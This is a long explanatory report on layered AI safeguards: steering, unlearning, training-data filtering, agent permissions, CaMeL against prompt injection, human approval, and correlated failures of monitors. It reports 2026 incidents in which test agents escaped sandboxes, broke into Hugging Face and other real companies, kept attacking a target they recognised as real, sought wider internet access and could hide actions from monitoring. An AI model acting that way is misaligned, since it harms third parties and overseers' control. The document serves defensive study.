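Suppose each token had only two activations, which average (3, 1) on texts about bridges and (1, 1) on other texts. The difference is (2, 0), or (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. Adding this vector with α = 4 changes a token's activations from (0.5, 2) to (4.5, 2), and the later layers then process the token as though the text were strongly about bridges. A safety control might instead use a vector that represents refusal.

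Adding such a vector to every prompt also disrupts responses to harmless ones, so researchers have developed more selective versions. Mitra describes one that adds the vector only when the activations do not resemble those of harmless prompts, and another that computes a correction designed to shrink to almost nothing on harmless prompts. Mitra no longer supports the experiments that compared them. More recently, *ALTSTEER* (2026) left the decision to refuse in place and steered only the wording of the refusal, towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

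### Prompting against steering

Steering appeals to researchers because it takes little computation and lets them specify which concept they are changing. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it works better than simply prompting the model.

The researchers tested 500 concepts on two open Gemma models from Google, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, they gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried to steer it to include the concept in its answers. They used five instructions to choose the steering strength and the other five to measure the result. A language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which a single low grade reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give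 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0.

One of the methods was the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that expresses each list of activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Its developers train it without labels, then use a language model to generate a likely description of each feature. Wu and colleagues also measured how well the methods detect a concept. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a text containing the concept above one that does not.

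| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning with adapters (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer together | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
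| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

Prompting steered the model best by a wide margin, and a classifier that only counted words detected concepts far better than the standard sparse autoencoder. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder's feature fixed most of its detection problem but did not improve steering.

The linear probe was almost the best detector but one of the worst ways to steer. Good results with a probe are therefore no reason to expect that steering along the same direction will work. Increasing the steering strength, α, did not solve the problem either, and with every method it made the model worse at following its instructions.

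AxBench tests control over ordinary topics and includes no attacks on the models. Prompting's high score doesn't make it a strong safeguard, because an attacker can also prompt the model.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied that bad labels had lowered sparse autoencoders' scores. They labelled features with users' tags on posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and kept the features that best matched a tag. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's fine-tuning with adapters, but below prompting.

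The gap with prompting mostly closed on the grade for including the concept, so much of the remaining gap must have come from less fluent or less relevant answers. This fits Jørgensen and Hansen's description of feature steering as "*controlled* damage" and their view that it is less useful in production. Their result also depends on starting from the features that match best. A safety team starts from a concept, such as a particular weapon, and an autoencoder may have no clean feature for it.

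### Unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. One well-known method, RMU, resembles circuit breaking. It trains the model to move its activations on hazardous text towards a very large vector in a fixed random direction, which is useless for answering questions. Zou and colleagues write this loss as ‖u′ − c × d‖, where u′ is the new list of activations on hazardous text, d is the random direction and c is a large constant. A second term again protects the model's behaviour on other text.

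Ideally the model would then behave as if it had never learned the material. Li and colleagues tested this with 43 questions based on WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of biology knowledge related to weapons but harmless in itself. Red teamers spent 240 hours trying to recover the answers from a model that had gone through RMU. Their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined, so the model still had some knowledge that the automated attacks had missed. The red teamers succeeded less often than in the HarmBench tests, possibly because none of them had technical experience in biosecurity.

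The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) lists unlearning as an exploratory method. It warns that modest further training may restore the removed knowledge, and that a model may also infer it from related material it retains. According to the Forum, developers in mid-2025 relied more on controls applied after release, which they could implement and assess more reliably.

### When the weights are public

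Internal changes matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Account bans, filters and logs run on the provider's servers, so they don't cover downloaded copies, and whoever runs a copy can leave out any probe or steering vector. Only changes built into the weights are included in the download, and the developer cannot recall the copies if someone later finds a problem.

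*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months. If that holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model, behind its provider's safeguards, may be available in an open model without them about a year later.

People who download an open model can train it further, so an internal change protects the model only if it survives that training. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed earlier work and found that further training consistently undid existing protections within several hundred steps, and often sooner. Each step updates the model's weights on a small batch of text.

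### Filtering the training data

The alternative is to keep the knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed documents about dual-use biology from the training data, then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge.

The filter works like the cascades that providers use on live traffic. It first checks every document against a list of keywords and keeps those with fewer than two of the listed terms in the training data, which is about 92% of documents. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it labels as being about the unwanted subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

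The researchers also tried a coarser version that skips the classifier and discards every document the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of documents from the main training data, undoubtedly including many harmless ones. In the final phase of training, which uses a smaller set of selected documents, the keyword list alone removed 9.36%, compared with 4.96% when the classifier also screened the flagged documents.

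#### Measuring missing knowledge

Showing that a model lacks some knowledge is difficult because it can answer multiple-choice questions correctly without that knowledge. Each question in WMDP-Bio has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore kept only the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. They also built a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the other options.

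The filtered models did no better than chance on that stricter version. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but slightly higher than a model with circuit breakers. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge or reasoning.

#### How long the effect lasted

The filtered models resisted further training on biology texts related to weapons for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Models protected by circuit breakers or other methods applied after training withstood less than a tenth as much. A smaller 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by O'Brien and colleagues, also suppressed abilities robustly by training on filtered data, but with models of at most 500 million parameters and only 500 steps.

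The longest run took about 17 hours on two processors, which many organisations could afford. The experiment therefore shows that filtering considerably increases the computation needed for recovery, but it doesn't establish how much a determined group with more computing power would need.

Training on harmless text can also disable some safeguards, which matters because companies routinely adapt open models to their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons. The circuit breakers soon stopped working, while the filtered models' knowledge of the removed subject did not increase. A company could therefore disable an open model's circuit breakers without meaning to or noticing.

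#### Where filtering falls short

A filtered model lacks the facts but can still use them if they appear in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage with the answer, the filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about the removed subject. Circuit breakers reduced this ability. Models with both filtering and circuit breakers generally resisted attacks better than models with either alone, but none of the models withstood a combined attack. The researchers point out that someone who can already find the dangerous passage may not gain much from giving it to a model.

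This limitation could be useful to a provider that keeps its weights private. The provider could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users in a trusted access tier. Vaccine researchers would get the knowledge they need, and nobody else could extract it by jailbreaking because the model would not contain it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the removed documents with false ones, hoping this would make the models harder to retrain than filtering alone. It made little difference, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

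It is uncertain how well these results carry over to the largest models. The test models were small by commercial standards, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the practical skill of making a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may piece together a dangerous ability from harmless material, which seems more likely with more capable models. It also notes that removing all dual-use science would make a model much less useful in medicine and security. Filtering can only help where the harm depends on knowledge that is rare in ordinary text, so it would not stop a model from writing a threatening letter.

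Several large developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, have publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, as of August 2025 none had given precise details of what or how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore could not tell how much of the protection in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments any commercial model had.

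## Permissions, rule gates and isolation for AI agents

Unlike a chat model, whose text does harm only when somebody uses it, an agent with tools can do harm by itself. It can delete a live database or publish a password in a single call (Yang, 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*).

Tool calls make the defender's job easier in one way, because they have a definite form, usually the name of a tool and a few arguments such as a recipient and a file. A control can check those arguments and ignore the text that led to them, so it works the same whether or not an attacker has fooled the model. This doesn't help with a question about nerve gas, where the answer itself is harmful.

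### One proposed action, check by check

Suppose a company's coding agent proposes a command that deletes a table of customer records.

The first check happens before the task begins, when the operator decides which tools and logins the agent gets. If the agent's database login is read-only, a command to change data fails regardless of the later checks. RAND similarly recommends restricting which internal services and network resources a model can reach.

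If the login allows deletion, the command goes to a rule gate. The gate in Yang's study has 174 rules, each a pattern that software checks against the text of the proposed action. A matching rule can allow the action, attach a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. The gate doesn't use a model, so an attacker can't get an action through by arguing for it. But an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. The gate also missed just over half of the harmful actions of kinds that its rules did not target.

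A list of permitted actions is the safer default, but it needs a narrow tool. An email tool has a recipient field, which a rule can compare with a list of addresses. A tool that runs any command on a computer can be given endless variations of a command, so a list of permitted commands will either be very restrictive or leave gaps.

Next, a second model can judge the action. Yang's judges received the action's type, tool, content and parameters, rated five kinds of risk and then gave a verdict. A judge may recognise a harmful command in an unfamiliar form, which a fixed pattern cannot. However, an attacker who controls the action's text can also use it to influence the judge.

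Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional check of this kind called auto-review. According to OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident, a second model reviews only the tool calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. This resembles the cascades used for text, since most actions never reach the more compute-intensive check.

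If the user approves the command, it runs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with restricted network access. A careful operator gives the sandbox a copy of the database, so a mistaken deletion destroys only the copy. Like the read-only login, the sandbox limits the damage even if nobody recognises the command as harmful.

### An agent that reads email and sends files

An assistant might be able to read a user's inbox, open the user's files and send email with attachments. An attacker could then email the user a message that tells the assistant to send back a confidential contract.

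A sandbox alone does not prevent this leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the sandbox permits outgoing mail, a manipulated agent can still send sensitive data in a plausible email. Network controls treat that email as ordinary traffic to the mail server.

The operator could withhold any of several permissions, at very different cost.

| Permission withheld | Can the message still cause a leak by email? | Useful work lost |
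|---|---|---|
| Reading incoming email | No, because it never reaches the agent | Nearly everything the assistant is for |
| Opening files | Yes, of anything in the inbox | Attaching and summarising documents |
| Sending any email | No | All automatic replies, though the agent can still write drafts |
| Sending to addresses the user has not approved | Not to the attacker's own address | Automatic replies to new correspondents |

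The last option, a rule gate, sacrifices the least usefulness. It sends an email only if the recipient is on the user's approved list, and saves the rest as drafts. If the assistant writes 50 emails a day and 45 go to approved addresses, the user has to send only five by hand. Even if the model follows the attacker's instructions, the gate stops it from sending the contract to the attacker.

This works only if the agent cannot edit the list. The list also can't include everyone who has ever written to the user, since that would include the attacker. An attacker who has taken over an approved contact's account could still receive the file, so the most sensitive files may need a stricter rule.

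If the assistant can also open web pages, share documents or send calendar invitations, each of those tools can carry information to an outsider and needs its own restriction. The rule also doesn't prevent other kinds of damage, since the malicious message could still cause the assistant to give the user a false summary or send the wrong file to a colleague.

### Separating instructions from data

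A fixed list of recipients is too coarse for some ordinary requests. For example, a user may ask the assistant to send the quarterly report to the address that a colleague, Priya, gave in her latest email. The request is legitimate, but the address comes from text that an attacker might have written.

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design for requests like this. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two language models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material and cannot call any tools. CaMeL adds an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan and labels each piece of data with where it came from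 and who may read it.

For the quarterly report, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The privileged model writes a plan: find Priya's latest email, extract the address, fetch the report and send it.
2. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a label showing that it came from an email. The report has a label listing the people who may read it.
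4. Before the tool sends anything, the interpreter checks whether the owner of that address may read the report. If not, it blocks the call.

If the email also contains an instruction to delete the user's files, no files are deleted, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. An attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false address, so dividing the work between two models is not enough. The check in step 4 is meant to stop the report from going to that address.

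*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of agent tasks and attacks, and kept task performance "comparable" to that of other systems. Performance could still be somewhat lower, and CaMeL's design suggests that losses are likely on tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text. For example, if a user says "do whatever the client asks in her latest email", the privileged model cannot write a full plan because it must not read the email that contains the necessary steps. The operator then has to refuse the task or let untrusted text influence the plan.

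The agent defence MetaSecAlign also did well against fixed attacks, but it failed once attacks adapted to it. CaMeL seems more likely to hold up because it relies on correct labels, correct policies and an interpreter without serious flaws, rather than on a model recognising an attack.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* questions whether CaMeL's interpreter can give strong guarantees about where information flows, because Python has features that make it hard to determine in advance what a program will do. It proposes a special-purpose language with the security labels built in. *CaMeLoT* instead uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, to check properties of a plan before it runs.

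CaMeL works entirely outside the model, so a company can use it with a model whose internals it cannot access. But it is more complicated than a list of approved addresses, because somebody has to write a policy for each tool and record who may read each file. These policies and records need updating when the company adds a tool or an employee leaves.

### Human approval

When a rule or policy cannot determine whether an action is acceptable, the system can ask a person. The weakness of this check is approval fatigue, where people who have approved many harmless requests in a row tend to stop reading new ones.

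Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a working day and one request in 2,000 is harmful. The user will see a harmful request about once every 40 working days, after approving nearly 2,000 harmless ones. If by then the user reads only one request in five and approves the rest unread, human approval will stop at most 20% of the harmful actions, and the others will go ahead with a person's formal approval.

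Approval can be more effective when an agent asks for it less often. An agent with narrow permissions and a sandbox can do most of its work without asking, because its mistakes there do little harm. The operator can then reserve approval for irreversible actions, such as payments and messages to strangers, and show the user the actual recipient and file in each request.

Evaluations of agent safeguards can give human reviewers too much credit. One of Yang's judges sent 47 of 560 harmful actions to a person instead of blocking them. Those actions count as caught only if the person refuses them, and Yang has no data on what reviewers do.

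Who reviews an agent's actions also matters. After one of OpenAI's models misbehaved during limited internal use, the company added a monitor that can pause a session. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the user then reviews the case and decides whether the model should continue. Users know what they asked for, so they are well placed to notice an unrelated action. But they also want the task finished and may not understand what a technical command would do.

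### Failures of isolation in 2026

Isolation is supposed to contain an agent even when every earlier check has failed. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed cases where isolation failed. The cases below all happened in testing or training, and none involved a customer's agent.

#### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and some on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, so it had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work.

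The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. This boundary failed because it was inadequate rather than simply misconfigured: OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found flaws in the service that nobody knew about. In the weeks before, many workloads had also shared one login to the service, a poor application of least privilege that contributed to the problem.

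The service also connected the sandboxes to each other. Agents working on separate tasks used it to exchange messages, passwords and discoveries, so each could build on what the others had found.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Later in July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

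OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to the tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package service. It took the service offline, fixed the known flaws, rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI did not detect the wider intrusion until 19 July, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face.

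The early July repair had fixed specific flaws but left the sandboxes connected to the package service. After the intrusion, OpenAI blocked all outbound connections from these workloads and removed the service from the environment. Code from high-risk workloads must now run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control.

The company also extended its monitoring. It had already used models to check other models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour, but not in these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation used by the monitored work. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that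 a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

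#### Anthropic's three breaches, disclosed on 30 July

The Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest from April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations.

Network isolation failed in test environments that Anthropic used with an outside partner, Irregular. Because of a misunderstanding between the companies, the environments were misconfigured and had internet access that both companies believed was closed, so the models did not have to break out to reach the internet.

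In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website shared a name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application. None of the organisations had contacted Anthropic, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

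The misconfiguration also weakened the models' own restraint. Anthropic's prompt had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, so they generally treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was simulated. Opus 4.7 eventually identified its target as real in its reasoning but continued the attack. Only the internal research model stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic cautions against drawing firm conclusions about the three models from so few cases.

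Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of a problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training. The company promised more continuous monitoring of test records and stricter checks on its vendors. It acknowledged that validating every internet path before the tests, or monitoring the logs during them, would have revealed the problem sooner.

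#### OpenAI's training run, 20 September

OpenAI's new network controls failed again within weeks. An agent in a training run was supposed to answer search questions using a stored copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the agent got past the restriction and contacted a public chatbot.

The failed boundary was the filter on domain-name lookups, the requests a computer makes to find a website's numerical address. OpenAI called this a gap in its controls. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes it as a configuration error, so this failure resembles Anthropic's more than the one in July.

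The known consequences were slight. Once the agent had a working connection, it sent the chatbot 18 questions, four of them about ways to reach more of the internet. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the agent never found the person it was looking for.

OpenAI's safety case, its written argument that the training was safe, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. Exame reports that monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. An agent with a wider connection could have done much more damage in that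 time.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the escape was the first OpenAI had disclosed since it announced tighter security in August. It may not have been the only one. The research firm Transluce AI reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, and OpenAI had not responded to Fortune's questions about it.

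OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted lookups to a short list of approved domains. It resumed training on 1 October. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company now intends to train these models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards.

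A "no internet access" rule is complicated to enforce because the training computers still need to connect to services for measurements, logging and authentication. When OpenAI set its own agents to attack these services, the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them, which gave the agents some limited form of internet access. The company says it has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

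On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses that a pilot review had found earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, they had not verified the fixes.

### What the incidents mean for customers' agents

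These incidents do not show how often a customer's agent would break out or attack somebody, because the developers had deliberately removed layers that customers normally have. OpenAI's July tests ran without its cyber classifiers, its usual instructions to the model or auto-review. Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the usual classifiers and monitoring. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that models in development may not have finished their safety training.

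OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software from the company's commercial products. It also ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic says that its public safeguards would have blocked what its models did.

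These claims are plausible, but the companies tested their own products on events that had already happened, so the agents had no chance to adapt to any of the safeguards. OpenAI calls the experiments on its instructions and auto-review preliminary, and it had improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. In September, staff received an alert almost at once but still took hours to stop the run.

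The incidents show that a capable agent may search persistently for a way around a restriction when it cannot finish its task. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their July messages came from a set that none of its models had ever solved. Customers also give agents impossible tasks, usually by accident, because a link is broken or a file is missing. A customer who relies on a sandbox without action review or monitoring recreates some of the conditions of the July test.

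Some evidence also comes from ordinary work rather than hacking tests. The OpenAI model that misbehaved in limited internal use was doing tasks for employees. OpenAI replayed a small set of those cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. It judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model found that a resource had disappeared, logged in to its user's other machines, and tried but failed to get into other employees' machines. Separate logins for each employee's machines, with permissions no wider than the job needs, would contain that kind of behaviour even when the monitor misses it.

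## Why layers fail together

Industries that deal with serious hazards rarely rely on a single safeguard. A nuclear power station, for example, has reliable equipment, systems that monitor it, and emergency plans in case it fails. Engineers call this defence in depth, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that AI needs it because no single technique guarantees enough safety. An extra layer helps to the extent that it stops cases the other layers miss.

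### The multiplication argument

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, only 1% of harmful actions will get past both, and a third such layer would cut this to 0.1%. Independent means that the second layer misses 10% of the actions the first one missed, the same rate as for the actions the first one caught. If both layers miss the same actions, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

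Doubts about the assumption of independent failure go back to the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program, so that the versions would rarely fail at once. Knight and Leveson tested this in an experiment published in 1986 and, according to Yang, found that the versions did not fail independently. A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee had shown that versions can fail together even if the teams work entirely separately, because some inputs are harder than others.

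Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which two layers both miss when they see the same input:

P = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent, positive if the layers miss the same cases more often than they would by chance, and 1 if they always miss the same cases.

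The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. If every miss counts as 1 and every catch as 0, ρ is the amount by which P exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. A list of ones and zeros with average p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)).

If two layers each miss 10% of cases, the rate at which both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 raises this rate to 1.9%, nearly twice the 1% expected if the layers failed independently.

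### A rule gate and two model judges

Yang tested the rule gate and model judges from the previous section on 560 agent actions that they should have blocked, and measured how often pairs of them missed the same actions. The table shows two of the pairs. One judge appears in both pairs, and the two judges are Claude models.

| | Rule gate and judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Separate miss rates | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
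| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.1% (about 6 actions) |
| Observed joint miss rate | 1.3% (7 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Correlation, ρ | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Equivalent number of layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |

The two judges have the same miss rate, so the square root in the formula is 0.105 × 0.895, or about 0.094. The observed rate exceeds the predicted one by about 0.041, so the correlation is 0.041/0.094, or about 0.43.

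One judge missed 59 harmful actions. The rule gate caught 52 of those, while the second judge caught only 30, despite catching nearly 90% of all harmful actions. The second judge was still useful, since it cut the number of misses by about half.

The last row of the table is Yang's measure of how many independent layers would do as well as the actual pair. It uses the geometric mean of the two miss rates, g = √(p₁p₂), as the rate for each imaginary layer. Since n independent layers with that rate would jointly miss gⁿ, setting gⁿ equal to the observed rate P gives:

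n = ln P / ln g

For the judges, the ratio is ln 0.0518 / ln 0.105, or about 1.32. For the gate and the judge, it is ln 0.0125 / ln 0.119, or about 2.06. If the judges had missed exactly the same actions, their ratio would have been 1.

### Judges from different companies

These figures count an action as caught if a judge refers it to a person. Counting referrals as misses raised the miss rate of one judge, an OpenAI model, from 1.4% to 9.8% and reversed five of Yang's findings. With this scoring, the six possible pairs of judges were still equivalent to fewer layers (1.22 to 1.44) than the rule gate paired with any one judge (1.86 to 2.09).

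All four judges together missed 19 actions, while the rule gate combined with any one judge missed between 7 and 14. Adding the rule gate to a single judge would therefore have given a company more protection than adding three more judges.

In Yang's test, choosing judges from different companies did not make their mistakes much more varied. Yang added a judge from DeepSeek on 431 of the harmful actions. Pairing it with each of the other judges was equivalent to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, about the same as two judges from one company, while pairing it with the rule gate was equivalent to 1.83.

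A layer's accuracy when tested alone was also a poor guide to how much it would add to a stack. Yang expanded the rule gate with rules for cloud services, which cut its own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But when added to stacks of three judges, the expanded gate caught no more harmful actions than the original, because the judges already caught all the extra ones. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions by itself, yet it caught a few that a stack of judges had missed.

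### Hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's explanation can account for correlations as large as the one between Yang's judges. Suppose 20% of harmful actions are hard to catch, and each judge independently misses half of those but catches all the easy ones. Each judge then misses 10% of harmful actions overall. Both miss a given hard action a quarter of the time, so they both miss 0.2 × 0.25, or 5%, of all harmful actions, rather than the 1% expected if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation is 0.44, even though neither judge influences the other.

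Yang estimates that shared difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the scoring and on how he measured difficulty. The rest could come from a shared weakness in how the judges work, but the data do not establish one. He also tested whether judges tended to miss the same disguised commands. If anything, they missed these together less often than plain ones, though this result depends on very few cases.

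A rule gate misses different cases from a layer that interprets the action, because it only matches text patterns, but it can still miss many of them. Yang developed one such gate, and his team added rules to it when tests exposed gaps. It missed only about 6% of the harmful actions in the two sets used for that work. On a third set, which covered cloud services and other subjects the rules did not target, it missed 52.9%. Even if its misses were independent of the other layer's, a gate with that miss rate would let through about half of the harmful actions the other layer missed.

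Yang also ran the layers on 558 risky pieces of code collected by another team. Under the stricter scoring, the gate missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407. Pairs that included the gate were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence, although they did better than pairs of judges. Even on Yang's own cases, the formal tests detected no correlation between the gate's failures and the judges' failures, which does not establish that they fail independently.

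Nobody adapted an attack to these layers either. The joint miss rate of 1.3% applies to a fixed collection of actions, and an attacker who looked for actions that both layers miss could get past them much more often.

### Monitors and the model's own refusals

A model's refusal training is also a layer, so a monitor is useful only when it catches a request the model would otherwise answer. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested how often this happens.

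Karne collected 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and used a language model to write each one at three levels of explicitness (indirect, direct and blunt) without changing its aim. He gave each version to Google's open Gemma 4 31B model eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

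The model refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered them when they were worded more softly. For 297 of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when judged against the original request.

Karne ran seven monitors on the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. Four were text classifiers and three read Gemma's activations. The table shows each monitor's recall (the share of harmful requests it caught) on the indirect versions. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the monitor missed and the model answered.

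| Monitor | Recall on requests the model refused | Recall on requests the model answered | Missed, out of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard (reads activations) | 66% | 24% | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that the model answered. The joint-miss formula applies here too if an answer counts as a miss by the model. Using these figures for the indirect requests, the correlation between the model's misses and the monitor's works out to about 0.08 for gpt-oss-safeguard, 0.30 for Qwen3Guard and 0.47 for the linear probe. The probe may add so little because it reads the activations of the same model whose refusals it is supposed to back up.

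The monitors caught more requests as the wording became blunter, so they seem to use explicitness as a sign of harm. Karne tested this by steering Qwen3Guard. He computed the average difference in its activations between indirect and blunt versions of the same requests, then added that difference while the classifier processed other indirect requests. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, although the text had not changed. A difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, while random changes of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that explicitness alone can change the verdict, though Karne steered only one classifier.

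### The cost of sharing a false positive budget

When an operator adds a monitor that can block requests by itself, its false alarms add to those of the existing monitors. Two monitors that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag almost 2%, unless they tend to flag the same ones.

Karne's best pair of monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, while gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 153. But the pair also flagged more harmless prompts (1.8%). With its threshold loosened to flag the same share, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116, so adding WildGuard accounted for only eight of the pair's 45 extra catches.

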